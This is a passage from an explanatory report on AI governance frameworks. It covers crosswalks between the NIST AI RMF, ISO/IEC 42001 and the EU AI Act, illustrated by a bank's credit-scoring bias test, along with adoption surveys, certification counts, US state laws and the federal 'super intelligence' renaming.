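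NIST's November report on its workshop about such incidents, IR 8621, deals with this division of knowledge. It lists areas for future work, including monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. The update will have to cover cases without an attacker, because an ordinary fault in the chatbot's search permissions could have disclosed the contract.

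IR 8621 records what participants thought and what NIST might do next, so it gives companies no reporting form or deadline. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, but many smaller failures will become public only if a company chooses to disclose them. The Future of Life Institute's index now has one indicator for publicly reported incidents and the company's response, and another for how openly the company reports incidents. A company that discloses a failure could lose marks on the first and gain them on the second. The graders choose the weights, so the company cannot know beforehand whether disclosing the failure will raise its grade.

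## Matching one document to another, and where the match fails

Many of the documents described so far overlap. For example, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act all expect a bank to look for unfair bias in its credit-scoring system. To avoid repeating work, the bank can use a crosswalk, a table that matches passages in one document to passages in another, to see how far work done under one counts under another. NIST publishes crosswalks for its framework, and consultants and software vendors offer many more. Crosswalks are good for finding related passages, but users can easily mistake a match for proof of compliance.

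### How to build a crosswalk

Matching starts with splitting each document into single requirements, because one sentence often contains several. Under Measure 2.11 in NIST's framework, for example, an organisation evaluates the bias problems it has identified and documents the results. These are two requirements, because a bank could do the evaluation without documenting the results.

Someone then compares each requirement in one document with each requirement in the other. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories and the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, so there are 2,736 pairs to compare before any items are split. A sensible shortcut is to sort both lists under broad headings, such as data or human oversight, and compare only the items under the same heading. This saves a lot of time but misses matches between items under different headings.

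Each comparison gets a mark of "full" if evidence for one requirement would also satisfy the other, "partial" if it would satisfy some of it, and "absent" if it would contribute nothing. The mark can depend on which requirement the comparison starts from. A bank that tests for bias every quarter also meets a requirement to test "at planned intervals", but a bank that meets this looser requirement by testing once a year does not meet the quarterly one.

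Matches also do not carry over from one pair of documents to the next. NIST's subcategory on bias might reasonably match an ISO control on testing AI systems, and that control might reasonably match the AI Act's article on accuracy. Yet a bias test does not show that a system is accurate. Three documents therefore need three comparisons, and 13 documents would need 78. Designers of large crosswalks usually avoid this by matching every document to one common list, which takes only 13 comparisons, but two requirements matched to the same item on the list may still have little to do with each other.

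In the last step, the organisation attaches evidence to each match by naming the record that proves it did the work, such as a test report or meeting minutes. For a partial match, it also writes down what is missing, which is often more useful than the "partial" mark itself. Bregkou's comparison of the AI Controls Matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 found 97 partial gaps, and a company needs to know how big they are before it can budget for closing them.

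### One bias test under three documents

Suppose an American bank also lends to consumers in Ireland, using a credit-scoring system it built itself. The bank sees a risk that the system treats women or older applicants unfairly, so it runs the latest version on the records of past customers who repaid their loans. The system would have approved 88% of 8,000 men and 84% of 6,000 women. The gap of 4 percentage points is within the bank's limit of 5, and the gap for age is smaller. The bank files a record of the date, system version, data, results and limit.

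The table gives one reasonable reading of how far that record goes.

| Document | Requirement | Match | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Evaluate bias and document the results (Measure 2.11) | Full | Nothing |
| NIST AI RMF | Decide how to treat each high-priority risk (Manage 1.3) | Absent | A decision to accept the gap or reduce it |
| NIST AI RMF | Monitor the system after launch (Manage 4.1) | Absent | Checks on live decisions |
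| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess the impact on individuals and society (clause 6) | Partial | Other effects on applicants, including those of foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Evaluate performance (clause 9) | Partial | Repeat tests, an internal audit and a management review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Justify the choice of controls (Statement of Applicability) | Absent | The whole statement |
| EU AI Act | Manage risks to health, safety and rights (Article 9) | Partial | Every risk except bias |
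| EU AI Act | Govern the data (Article 10) | Partial | An examination of the training data |
| EU AI Act | Write technical documentation (Article 11) | Partial | A description of the system's design and how it works |
| EU AI Act | Provide for human oversight (Article 14) | Absent | A way for staff to question and override a score |

Only one of the ten matches is full, the one with Measure 2.11, and even that one provides limited assurance. With groups of this size, the true gap between men and women could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 5.2 points, so the system might exceed the bank's limit. The bank also chose that limit itself, and it would still have had a full match with a limit of 10.

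A careless crosswalk would do the most harm with Article 10, which looks like an obvious match because it mentions bias. The article concerns the data a company uses to train and test a system, whereas the bank tested the system's output. The bank's data also includes only customers it once approved. If its old methods turned away many reliable women, those women are missing from the records, and the test could not reveal the problem.

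The bank has more to do under the Act than the table shows. Before putting the system into use, it must assess whether the system conforms to the Act and sign a declaration. For credit scoring, it can make this assessment without an outside body. The rules for credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

Dhiman, who compares the same three documents, also uses credit scoring as an example. He concludes that model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs and a fundamental rights impact assessment can form one set of records that serves certification, internal risk management and legal compliance. That seems right for the whole set, provided that somebody has gone through the partial matches and added what each document needs, but the bias test alone would not serve all three purposes.

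### Three differences that no table removes

Dhiman's main argument is that many crosswalks make the three documents look like substitutes, when they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in their idea of risk. He argues that better wording or a more detailed table would not remove these differences.

The simplest mismatch is legal status. The AI Act is binding law, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, while the other two documents are voluntary. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that the bank's scoring system meets the Act, and Dhiman calls treating it as proof "a category error with liability consequences". However, under Article 40, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" adopted for the purpose is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Those standards have been slow to arrive, which was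 one stated reason for postponing the deadlines.

The documents also govern different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, NIST's framework covers risk management over a system's life, and the AI Act covers a particular system and the companies that supply or use it. If the bank builds a second scoring system for car loans, it can keep its committee and its policy on bias, but the Act requires new data checks and documentation for that system. A crosswalk that matched the policy to Article 10 would wrongly imply that the bank had already done the data checks.

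The third difference is the method for deciding what is risky. The AI Act mostly uses a list, and credit scoring is on it, so the bank's system is legally high-risk whatever its test results. Under NIST's framework, the bank estimates the risk in context, and it might rate a system as low-risk if the system only decides whether a customer gets a €300 store card. Conversely, the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit, but the bank might well rate such a system as high-risk because wrongly freezing accounts can leave people unable to pay their rent.

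Dhiman recommends recording each verdict separately and never averaging them. An average would mislead, since a favourable internal score cannot cancel a legal duty. He also cites legal scholars who criticise the Act's list for paying too little attention to how likely and how severe the harm is in practice. The criticism is fair, but a list lets the bank know its duties before it has measured anything.

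Dhiman proposes a two-part taxonomy to keep the differences visible. Five layers separate the purpose of a rule, the thing it governs, its idea of risk, the controls and the evidence. Eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight, group the requirements. For the bank, the principle that lending should not discriminate would lead to a fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, then to Article 10, and then to the test record. An auditor could follow the links back from the record to the principle.

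The eight domains are supposed to stay the same when the law changes. They did not change with the 2026 postponement, but that was an easy test because the amendments mostly moved dates and left the duties for high-risk systems unchanged. NIST's revision of its framework will probably be a harder test.

Nobody has tested the taxonomy in a working organisation. Dhiman acknowledges that it is conceptual, and he wrote the two worked examples himself as illustrations. He suggests that future studies apply it to real systems and measure how many duplicated controls it removes and how many gaps it finds, compared with separate teams working on each document. For now, the claim that it reduces duplication is plausible but unproven. His argument about the three differences is better supported because it is based on the texts, which any reader can check.

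### What 13 documents contain

Dhiman compared three documents in depth, while *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 well-known documents from 2023 to 2025. The project, led from MIT, extracted all 831 measures for reducing AI risks from these documents. NIST's Generative AI Profile supplied 203 of them (it has 212 suggested actions, but the researchers kept only items that met their definition of a risk-reducing measure). A British government guide from 2023 supplied another 170, so these two documents account for 45% of the total.

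The researchers first sorted the measures from four documents. They tried grouping them in several ways, including by risk and by who carries them out, and settled on grouping them by both the stage of a system's life and whether the work is technical or organisational. After three rounds of revision they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which fitted 815 of the measures. The other 16 included "avoiding hype" and having a good safety culture, which are hard to turn into a task for anyone in particular.

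| Kind of measure | Measures | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 | 9 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Aligning models with human values | 9 | 5 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Protection against conflicts of interest | 8 | 3 |

Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users first and widening access only after further checks. It has eight measures against 127 for testing and auditing, but the gap doesn't show their relative importance, because staged deployment is a single idea that takes a sentence or two to recommend, while there are many kinds of test. The count also depends on how finely a document divides its advice. The third draft of the EU's code of practice yielded only 16 measures, although the final code requires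 more of developers than NIST's profile does. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't indicate how important a measure is or how many companies have adopted it. The column showing the number of documents is probably the better one to use, and by that standard conflicts of interest get the least attention.

The scan also found that the documents define "risk management" differently. All 13 refer to it, and most definitions include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. NIST adds governance, while others stress monitoring a system in use. Some experts were also unsure of the term. In an earlier survey on safety practices at AI companies, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management", the highest share for any practice.

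Saeri and colleagues make the same complaint about "red teaming", but here they rely more on the 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues than on their own counts. OWASP and IMDA still use the term for different tests, so a crosswalk should compare who does the work, what they do and how it reduces the risk, rather than match the two by name.

That kind of reading is hard to automate. The researchers tried extracting the measures with language models, but the models sometimes invented measures, merged them or left them out, so people did the extraction. Newer models may do better, but a vendor that sells automatic crosswalks should still be able to explain how it checks them.

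The scan has several other limits. The researchers hand-picked the documents by following references and looking up prominent authors and organisations, rather than searching systematically. They excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single sector. Most of the documents come from the United States, the EU or the UK and concern the most capable models. The 13 documents include a California bill that never became law but omit ISO/IEC 42001. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure whether any of the 831 measures works, what it costs or how it interacts with the others. A company can learn from the database that 12 of the 13 documents recommend testing or auditing, but not which test would have prevented a particular harm.

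### Forty-two controls

No company is going to manage 831 separate measures. The Unified Control Framework (2025), one of the 13 documents, is an attempt at a much shorter list by Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. It reduces many overlapping requirements to 42 controls and links each control to the risks it addresses and the legal requirements it helps to meet. For example, it links CONTROL-037, "implement AI alignment validation system", to the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones.

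The links to risks help the bank see which controls it might drop if it decides that a risk no longer applies, which a plain list of good practices would not show. Only seven of the 13 documents in the scan connect their measures to risks explicitly, and four do not connect them at all.

A short list of controls is also easier to manage. The bank would assign its bias tests to one control, make one person responsible for it and link the results to each document. That person might mark the control as complete once the test is done, but it would be complete for Measure 2.11 and incomplete for Article 10. The bank therefore needs to record completion separately for each document. This applies Dhiman's point about keeping the verdicts separate, and a company can use the 42 controls with his layers.

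There is no correct number of controls. A scheme for intelligent transport systems, which Dhiman describes as closely related to his own, covers the same three documents with twelve controls. A shorter list is easier to administer, but each control has to cover more, so more of the matches will be partial.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested their framework by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state repealed and replaced in May 2026. The controls may well remain relevant, because a bank still has to test for bias, but someone has to map them to the new law. The original exercise could show only that 42 controls cover a statute on paper, not that companies using them have fewer failures or spend less.

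### Two names for the same technology

Any common list also depends on consistent terms, and in September 2026 the US government changed the most important one. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The White House's reason was that the old term understates what current systems can do.

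The order changes much less in law. According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other documents stay as they are unless Congress or an agency changes them separately. The order also uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, so the federal term “super intelligence” includes email spam filters. The State Department also treats new and old text differently. Its staff must use the new term in emails, speeches and job titles but leave legal language and historical records unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

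Organisations therefore now have to work with both "AI" and "SI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, sees this as the practical problem for governance teams, since "SI" will appear in federal material while state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires continue to use "AI". NIST already uses both. It updated its main page on the subject the day after the order, and the page is now titled "Super intelligence", but its menu still lists the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's November draft on uplift and its report on managing incidents both use "SI". A compliance officer who searches for only one of the terms could miss the framework or the new documents.

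Other agencies also use the terms inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Department of Energy had announced a set of awards for super intelligence, but half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it.

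The industry already used the new term, "superintelligence", usually to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The Future of Life Institute means this kind of system, not ordinary software such as spam filters, when it gives a company credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence. Matching documents by their wording would therefore put that call for a ban next to federal advice on everyday banking software.

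The American bank in the example has this problem with its own regulator. In its framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) defines super intelligence as the technologies in the legal definition of AI, plus their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A bank cannot list the promise of its systems in an inventory, so in practice it will have to use the first half of the definition, which covers the technologies themselves.

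The OCC's framework also shows that a shared word does not determine which guidance applies. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC considers it more relevant to generative systems and to agents that act by themselves. The OCC has a separate bulletin on managing the risks of other models, and a conventional credit-scoring system would fall mainly under that. The OCC also has its own idea of risk. It tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category, and suggests rating a system by its possible consequences, its authority and how closely people oversee it. On that basis, a simple program that can move money could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

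The bank can handle the two names by adding a column to its crosswalk for each document's term and its definition. It can safely read SI as AI in federal documents that rely on the existing legal definition, but neither term necessarily means the same in Europe. The AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, whereas the American definition has no such exception. An old scorecard with rules set by the bank's staff might therefore count as super intelligence under the American definition but not as AI under the AI Act.

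Even the American half of that column may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the definition of AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to keep the term AI except for models at or near superhuman ability, according to Giella. If Congress wrote that distinction into law, SI and AI would no longer be interchangeable, and the bank would have to recheck every match that treated them as the same.

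## How organisations choose among the documents, and what having no single authority does

A bank that keeps a crosswalk has already decided which documents to follow. Other organisations' choices are harder to find out. Many people say in surveys that a framework influences them, but far fewer work for an organisation that has let an outsider check whether it follows one.

### What people say they use

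Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by a Stanford University institute, has the best figures for named documents. In a survey the institute ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 36% of organisations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% said NIST's AI RMF did. About 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Their respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment.

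With 500 answers, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the standard's small lead over NIST could be due to chance. The choice of respondents matters more, because a company with somebody in charge of AI governance is more likely than most to have come across ISO/IEC 42001. The share among all companies is presumably lower. "Influence" is also a loose word, since someone who borrowed one idea from a summary of the standard could give the same answer as someone whose company holds a certificate.

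Respondents could name several influences, and they named laws more often than voluntary guidance. The most common was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, at 60%, followed by the AI Act at 43%. The share naming the OECD's AI principles fell from 21% to 16% in the year that Stanford and McKinsey added the ISO and NIST documents to the list. Some respondents may have named the OECD's principles earlier only because the list had no closer match.

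Other surveys are about AI governance in general. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), written with the software company Credo AI, covers the widest range of countries, but its survey data are from spring 2024, only a few months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed people in those professions about AI policies. Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) comes from a firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

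| Survey | Who answered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, winter 2025–26 | About 500 organisations, none in China | 36% name ISO/IEC 42001, 33% the AI RMF | Stated influence |
| IAPP, spring 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | 77% of organisations work on AI governance | Activity, whatever document it follows |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 professionals | 38% have a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier | Having a policy |
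| Schellman, 2026 | 525 professionals in the US | 74% think they could pass an AI audit today | Confidence |

None of these results measures awareness of a particular document or proves that organisations use it. CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* shows that the 27% in Schellman's announcement are respondents who described their own programmes as fully mature. The announcement contrasts them with the 74% and says they "actually are" ready, but nobody audited either group. A company can also pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with a programme some way short of mature.

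### How many certificates there are

Certificates are better evidence because they involve an audit, but nobody has published a reliable total for ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of ISO's yearly count, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, had 96,709 certificates.

Even when ISO adds the AI standard, the count may be incomplete. The summary draws on IAF CertSearch, a global database that certifiers are supposed to fill in. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce this, and it warned German certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that publishing the data there might breach accreditation law.

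There are only a few clues about how many organisations have adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January that it had been among the first 100 organisations in the world to get a certificate. This is the company's own claim, and it doesn't give a total, because others may have been certified between BCG's certification and the announcement. In April, BSI (2026) wrote that "only a small number of organizations" had been certified. There were also few certifiers. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that by September the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin and notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

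Thirty-six per cent of 500 organisations is about 180, and if BSI was right, most of those were probably using parts of the standard without a certificate. However, in an August 2026 opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank, Anda Bologa lists some very large certificate holders: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. A few hundred certificates could therefore nominally cover a large share of the AI that people use, though companies choose the scope of their own certificates.

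### When a state law names a framework

A legislature can give a voluntary document legal effect without requiring anyone to follow it. One way is to create an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving a stated fact.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the leading example of a law that gave voluntary guidance legal weight. It would have required organisations that use AI for important decisions about people, such as lending or hiring, to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could have demonstrated this care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. A company that had found and fixed a violation could also have used the framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of an affirmative defence.

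Colorado's AI Act was replaced before any court applied it. Its start date had been postponed from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit against the law, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as covering transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

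The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the loss of the defences as less significant than it appears. That seems right, because a defence is worth little once the duty it applied to is gone. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a bank could offer its NIST-based tests as evidence in a discrimination case, though the legislature no longer promises that they would help.

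Texas has had a legal defence in force since January 2026, but lawyers describe it differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents it as a safe harbour for a defendant that substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a legal summary, treats compliance with the profile as one of several ways a company might discover a violation. The two readings would give different results if a bank followed the profile but the attorney general found a violation in its chatbot that the bank had missed. The bank would escape liability under DLA Piper's reading but not under the narrower one, because it had not discovered the violation itself.

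The wording favours the narrow reading. The clause DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense as a way of discovering a violation and is hard to explain otherwise. Until a court rules, a careful company would follow a framework and also run the reviews.

NIST's profile is hard to use as a legal test because nobody has defined how many of its 212 suggestions an organisation must follow for "substantial" compliance. The Texas clause also refers to the profile's most recent version, so NIST could change what the defence requires by publishing an update. ISO/IEC 42001 would be easier to apply in court because it sets requirements that organisations can be certified against.

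California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to define the frontier. The Act requires the largest developers of these models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer could still adopt very little of NIST's advice, but it would have to describe its approach publicly.

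All these state rules are vulnerable to federal action. Lowenstein Sandler mentions a Trump administration order challenging state AI laws, and a company deciding whether to spend money to qualify for a defence that a state offers has to consider that the defence may disappear.

### Customers and insurers

Customers' purchasing requirements probably influence which document a company picks more than state law does. A supplier of business software might receive 60 questionnaires about AI a year and spend 12 hours on each, for a total of 720 hours. If a certificate lets it skip half of the questions, it saves 360 hours a year, whether or not the certificate improves safety. Bologa, writing for CEPA, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the first global trust mark for AI because it gives nervous corporate customers evidence from an outside auditor.

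Evidence from other fields fits this account. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses about standards of every kind, mostly from Europe and from small and medium-sized organisations. Respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, and cited regulation and suppliers' requirements as reasons for using them day to day. Dhiman writes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline, but gives no count of contracts that mention it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

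Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to care whether a control works, because they pay when it fails. Some have begun to use test results to set prices. Schellman is also an authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a company that arranges insurance for them. But insurers need years of claims to price a policy well, and generative AI has not been in wide use that long, so it is too early to say that certified companies pay less for insurance.

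Within a company, the choice may depend on which department acts first. Dhiman describes security teams adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, risk and engineering teams adopting NIST's framework, and lawyers reading the AI Act on their own. Each choice is sensible for the people who make it, but the company can end up with separate inventories of the same AI systems.

### Europe's official standards, and their lateness

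The European Union comes closest to having one recognised source. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for particular duties in the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and following it gives a presumption of conformity with those duties.

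Suppose, for example, that a harmonised standard set out how to examine training data, and the bank with a credit-scoring system in Ireland followed it. Regulators would have to assume that the system met whatever part of the Act's data rules the standard covered, unless they had evidence otherwise. Without such a standard, the bank has to work out for itself what the rules require, then defend its answer. Following the standard is still voluntary, but few companies would turn down the protection.

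ISO/IEC 42001 does not give them that protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the presumption will apply to the European committee's own standards, some of which adapt ISO/IEC texts. A company with an ISO certificate will have done much of the work but will not get the legal benefit.

The Commission originally asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first one in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, and in August the Commission had not yet recognised it. The high-risk duties had been due to start on 2 August. If that date had held, companies would have had only one standard to work from, and it would have been a few weeks old and had no legal effect.

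The missing standards became one of the main arguments for delaying the duties. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and lawmakers reached agreement on 7 May 2026. Uses such as credit scoring now have until December 2027, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, with those dates as the latest possible start, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates. That was probably wise, because companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and a company that wanted to avoid the duties would have had a reason to want slow drafting.

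### Does having many sources slow adoption?

Europe's experience does not fully fit the common complaint that organisations hold back because so many bodies publish guidance and none has final authority. The complaint combines four separate problems: organisations wait, duplicate work or pick the easiest document, and small firms give up.

Waiting can be rational. Suppose following a document now would cost a company *C*. There is a probability *q* that its customers or regulators settle on a different document, in which case it must redo a share *r* of the work:

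expected waste = *q* × *r* × *C*

If *C* is €100,000, *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.6, the expected waste is €30,000. A supplier that would earn an extra €80,000 from customers who want a certificate should go ahead, while a shop whose customers never ask for one should wait. A good crosswalk lowers *r* because more of the work carries over. A single authority lowers *q*, but only after it has published. While it is still drafting, *q* could be 0.9 because everybody knows that a new text is coming. The expected waste is then €54,000, so a company may have more reason to wait while a single authority is drafting than when it has two existing documents to choose between.

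Companies that waited to comply with Colorado's law saved money. A company that built a NIST-based programme in 2025 purely to comply paid for a legal defence it will never use, although the programme may still be useful.

The survey evidence on waiting is weak. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 41% named regulatory uncertainty as a main obstacle to responsible AI measures, against 40% the year before. More people named gaps in knowledge and training (59%) or a shortage of money and other resources (48%). "Regulatory uncertainty" could mean too many documents or, just as easily, laws that keep changing. In IAPP's older survey, 22% of respondents could not keep up with changing laws, guidance and requirements, while 49% reported poor understanding of their obligations within the organisation. The same share reported poor understanding of the technology, which a single authority on guidance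 would not fix.

Adoption of responsible AI policies also rose as the number of documents grew. The share of organisations without any such policy fell from 24% to 11% between the two Stanford and McKinsey surveys. In ISACA's poll, 25% had no active AI policy, which illustrates how much the sample matters. So having many sources has not stopped organisations from acting. It is impossible to tell from these surveys whether they would have acted faster with one source, because no comparable economy had only one.

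It is clear how companies come to duplicate work, but not how much they duplicate. Dhiman draws on practitioners' accounts to describe companies keeping parallel risk registers, oversight procedures and monitoring reports, but has no figures for the cost. Bologa expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, for their customers, and the new European standard, to comply with the law.

Some of that cost is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Stanford HAI reports that most organisations with under $1 billion in revenue expected to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. A company that spends $2 million out of $500 million in revenue is using 0.4% of it, while one that spends $25 million out of $30 billion is using less than 0.1%. Small firms also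 can't count on exemptions. Alston & Bird points out that Colorado's new law doesn't exempt small businesses that deploy AI.

It is much harder to establish whether small firms give up, because those that did are unlikely to answer a survey about AI governance. Only 8% of IAPP's respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 employees. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without one. A small firm may have nobody to appoint as owner, and merging the documents would not change that.

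Companies have an incentive to pick the easiest document where a law accepts any recognised framework, as in Texas, or where two routes lead to the same badge. There is little direct evidence of how often they do this. The closest evidence is how developers choose benchmarks. Stanford HAI found that, for seven leading models released in 2025, almost all the developers published results on the same well-known tests of ability, such as GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench Verified for software. Most results were missing for tests of safety, fairness and factual accuracy, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these tests.

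Developers have settled on common tests for ability but not for safety. No authority chose either set of tests, and both come from many unrelated publishers, so the number of sources cannot explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that customers compare models on ability, so developers lose sales by omitting an ability score but very few by omitting a safety score. Another reason, according to Stanford HAI, is that fairness depends heavily on context, and a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Stanford HAI also notes that developers do run safety tests internally. Context is a weaker explanation for the lack of common jailbreak tests, because resistance to jailbreaks is similar from one product to the next.

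### The case for variety

Bengio and colleagues write that governments can entrench measures that don't work by acting too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive evidence. Choosing one official document poses the same dilemma. NIST's 2024 conclusion that language models gave would-be biological attackers little extra help was in doubt within a year, so a single mandatory text based on it would soon have become unreliable.

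Having several documents also suits the range of users. A hospital buying a tool to summarise records and a developer training a frontier model have so little in common that one document for both would be very long or very vague. And if several bodies try different approaches, others can copy whichever works best.

The weakness in that last argument is that trying many approaches doesn't show which works best unless somebody measures the results. The MIT-led catalogue of 831 measures has no data on whether they reduce harm, and hardly any organisation publishes results that would fill the gap.

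A single text might also add less than its supporters expect. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, covering four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, so they already largely agreed on what to cover. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Agreeing on a common document would not make these provisions binding.

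Privacy offers a hint of what happens when one source is legally binding and others are voluntary. In a separate survey by ISACA, 82% of respondents said their organisations used a framework or law to manage privacy. The most common was the GDPR, which carries heavy fines, at 51%, followed by NIST's voluntary Privacy Framework at 45%. Companies can apparently work with several sources. Some 31% of respondents found their privacy obligations easy to understand, while 20% found them difficult.

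### What happened in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has had competing standards for much longer. The payment card companies introduced their data security standard, PCI DSS, in 2004. ISO/IEC 27001 followed in 2005, and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. No body ever merged them, and the pressure to adopt each came from a different source. Shops had to follow the card standard to accept cards, business customers asked for ISO certificates, and a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use NIST's framework. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they followed any of several recognised frameworks, much as Colorado later tried to do for AI.

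NIST made the overlap easier to manage by listing the matching parts of other standards beside each outcome in its framework. The 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 are good evidence that a voluntary standard can spread widely without a monopoly, though they took almost two decades to accumulate.

Wide adoption did not guarantee security. The American retailer Target passed its assessment against the card standard in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

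The cybersecurity precedent is less reassuring for AI because there is less reliable data on how often AI fails. Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes their data, so outsiders have a rough idea of how often security fails. For AI, the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each case, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, while the OECD's automated monitor of news reports was averaging 326 a month by January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Without a better count, insurers and regulators will struggle to learn which documents prevent harm.

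The other difference is that AI changes faster. ISO revised its security standard in 2013 and again in 2022, and companies could plan around that schedule. AI developers release new models every few months, and NIST began revising the AI RMF before ISO had started to count certificates for its AI standard. If guidance on AI takes as long to settle as guidance on security did, most of the models it was written for will have been retired by then.
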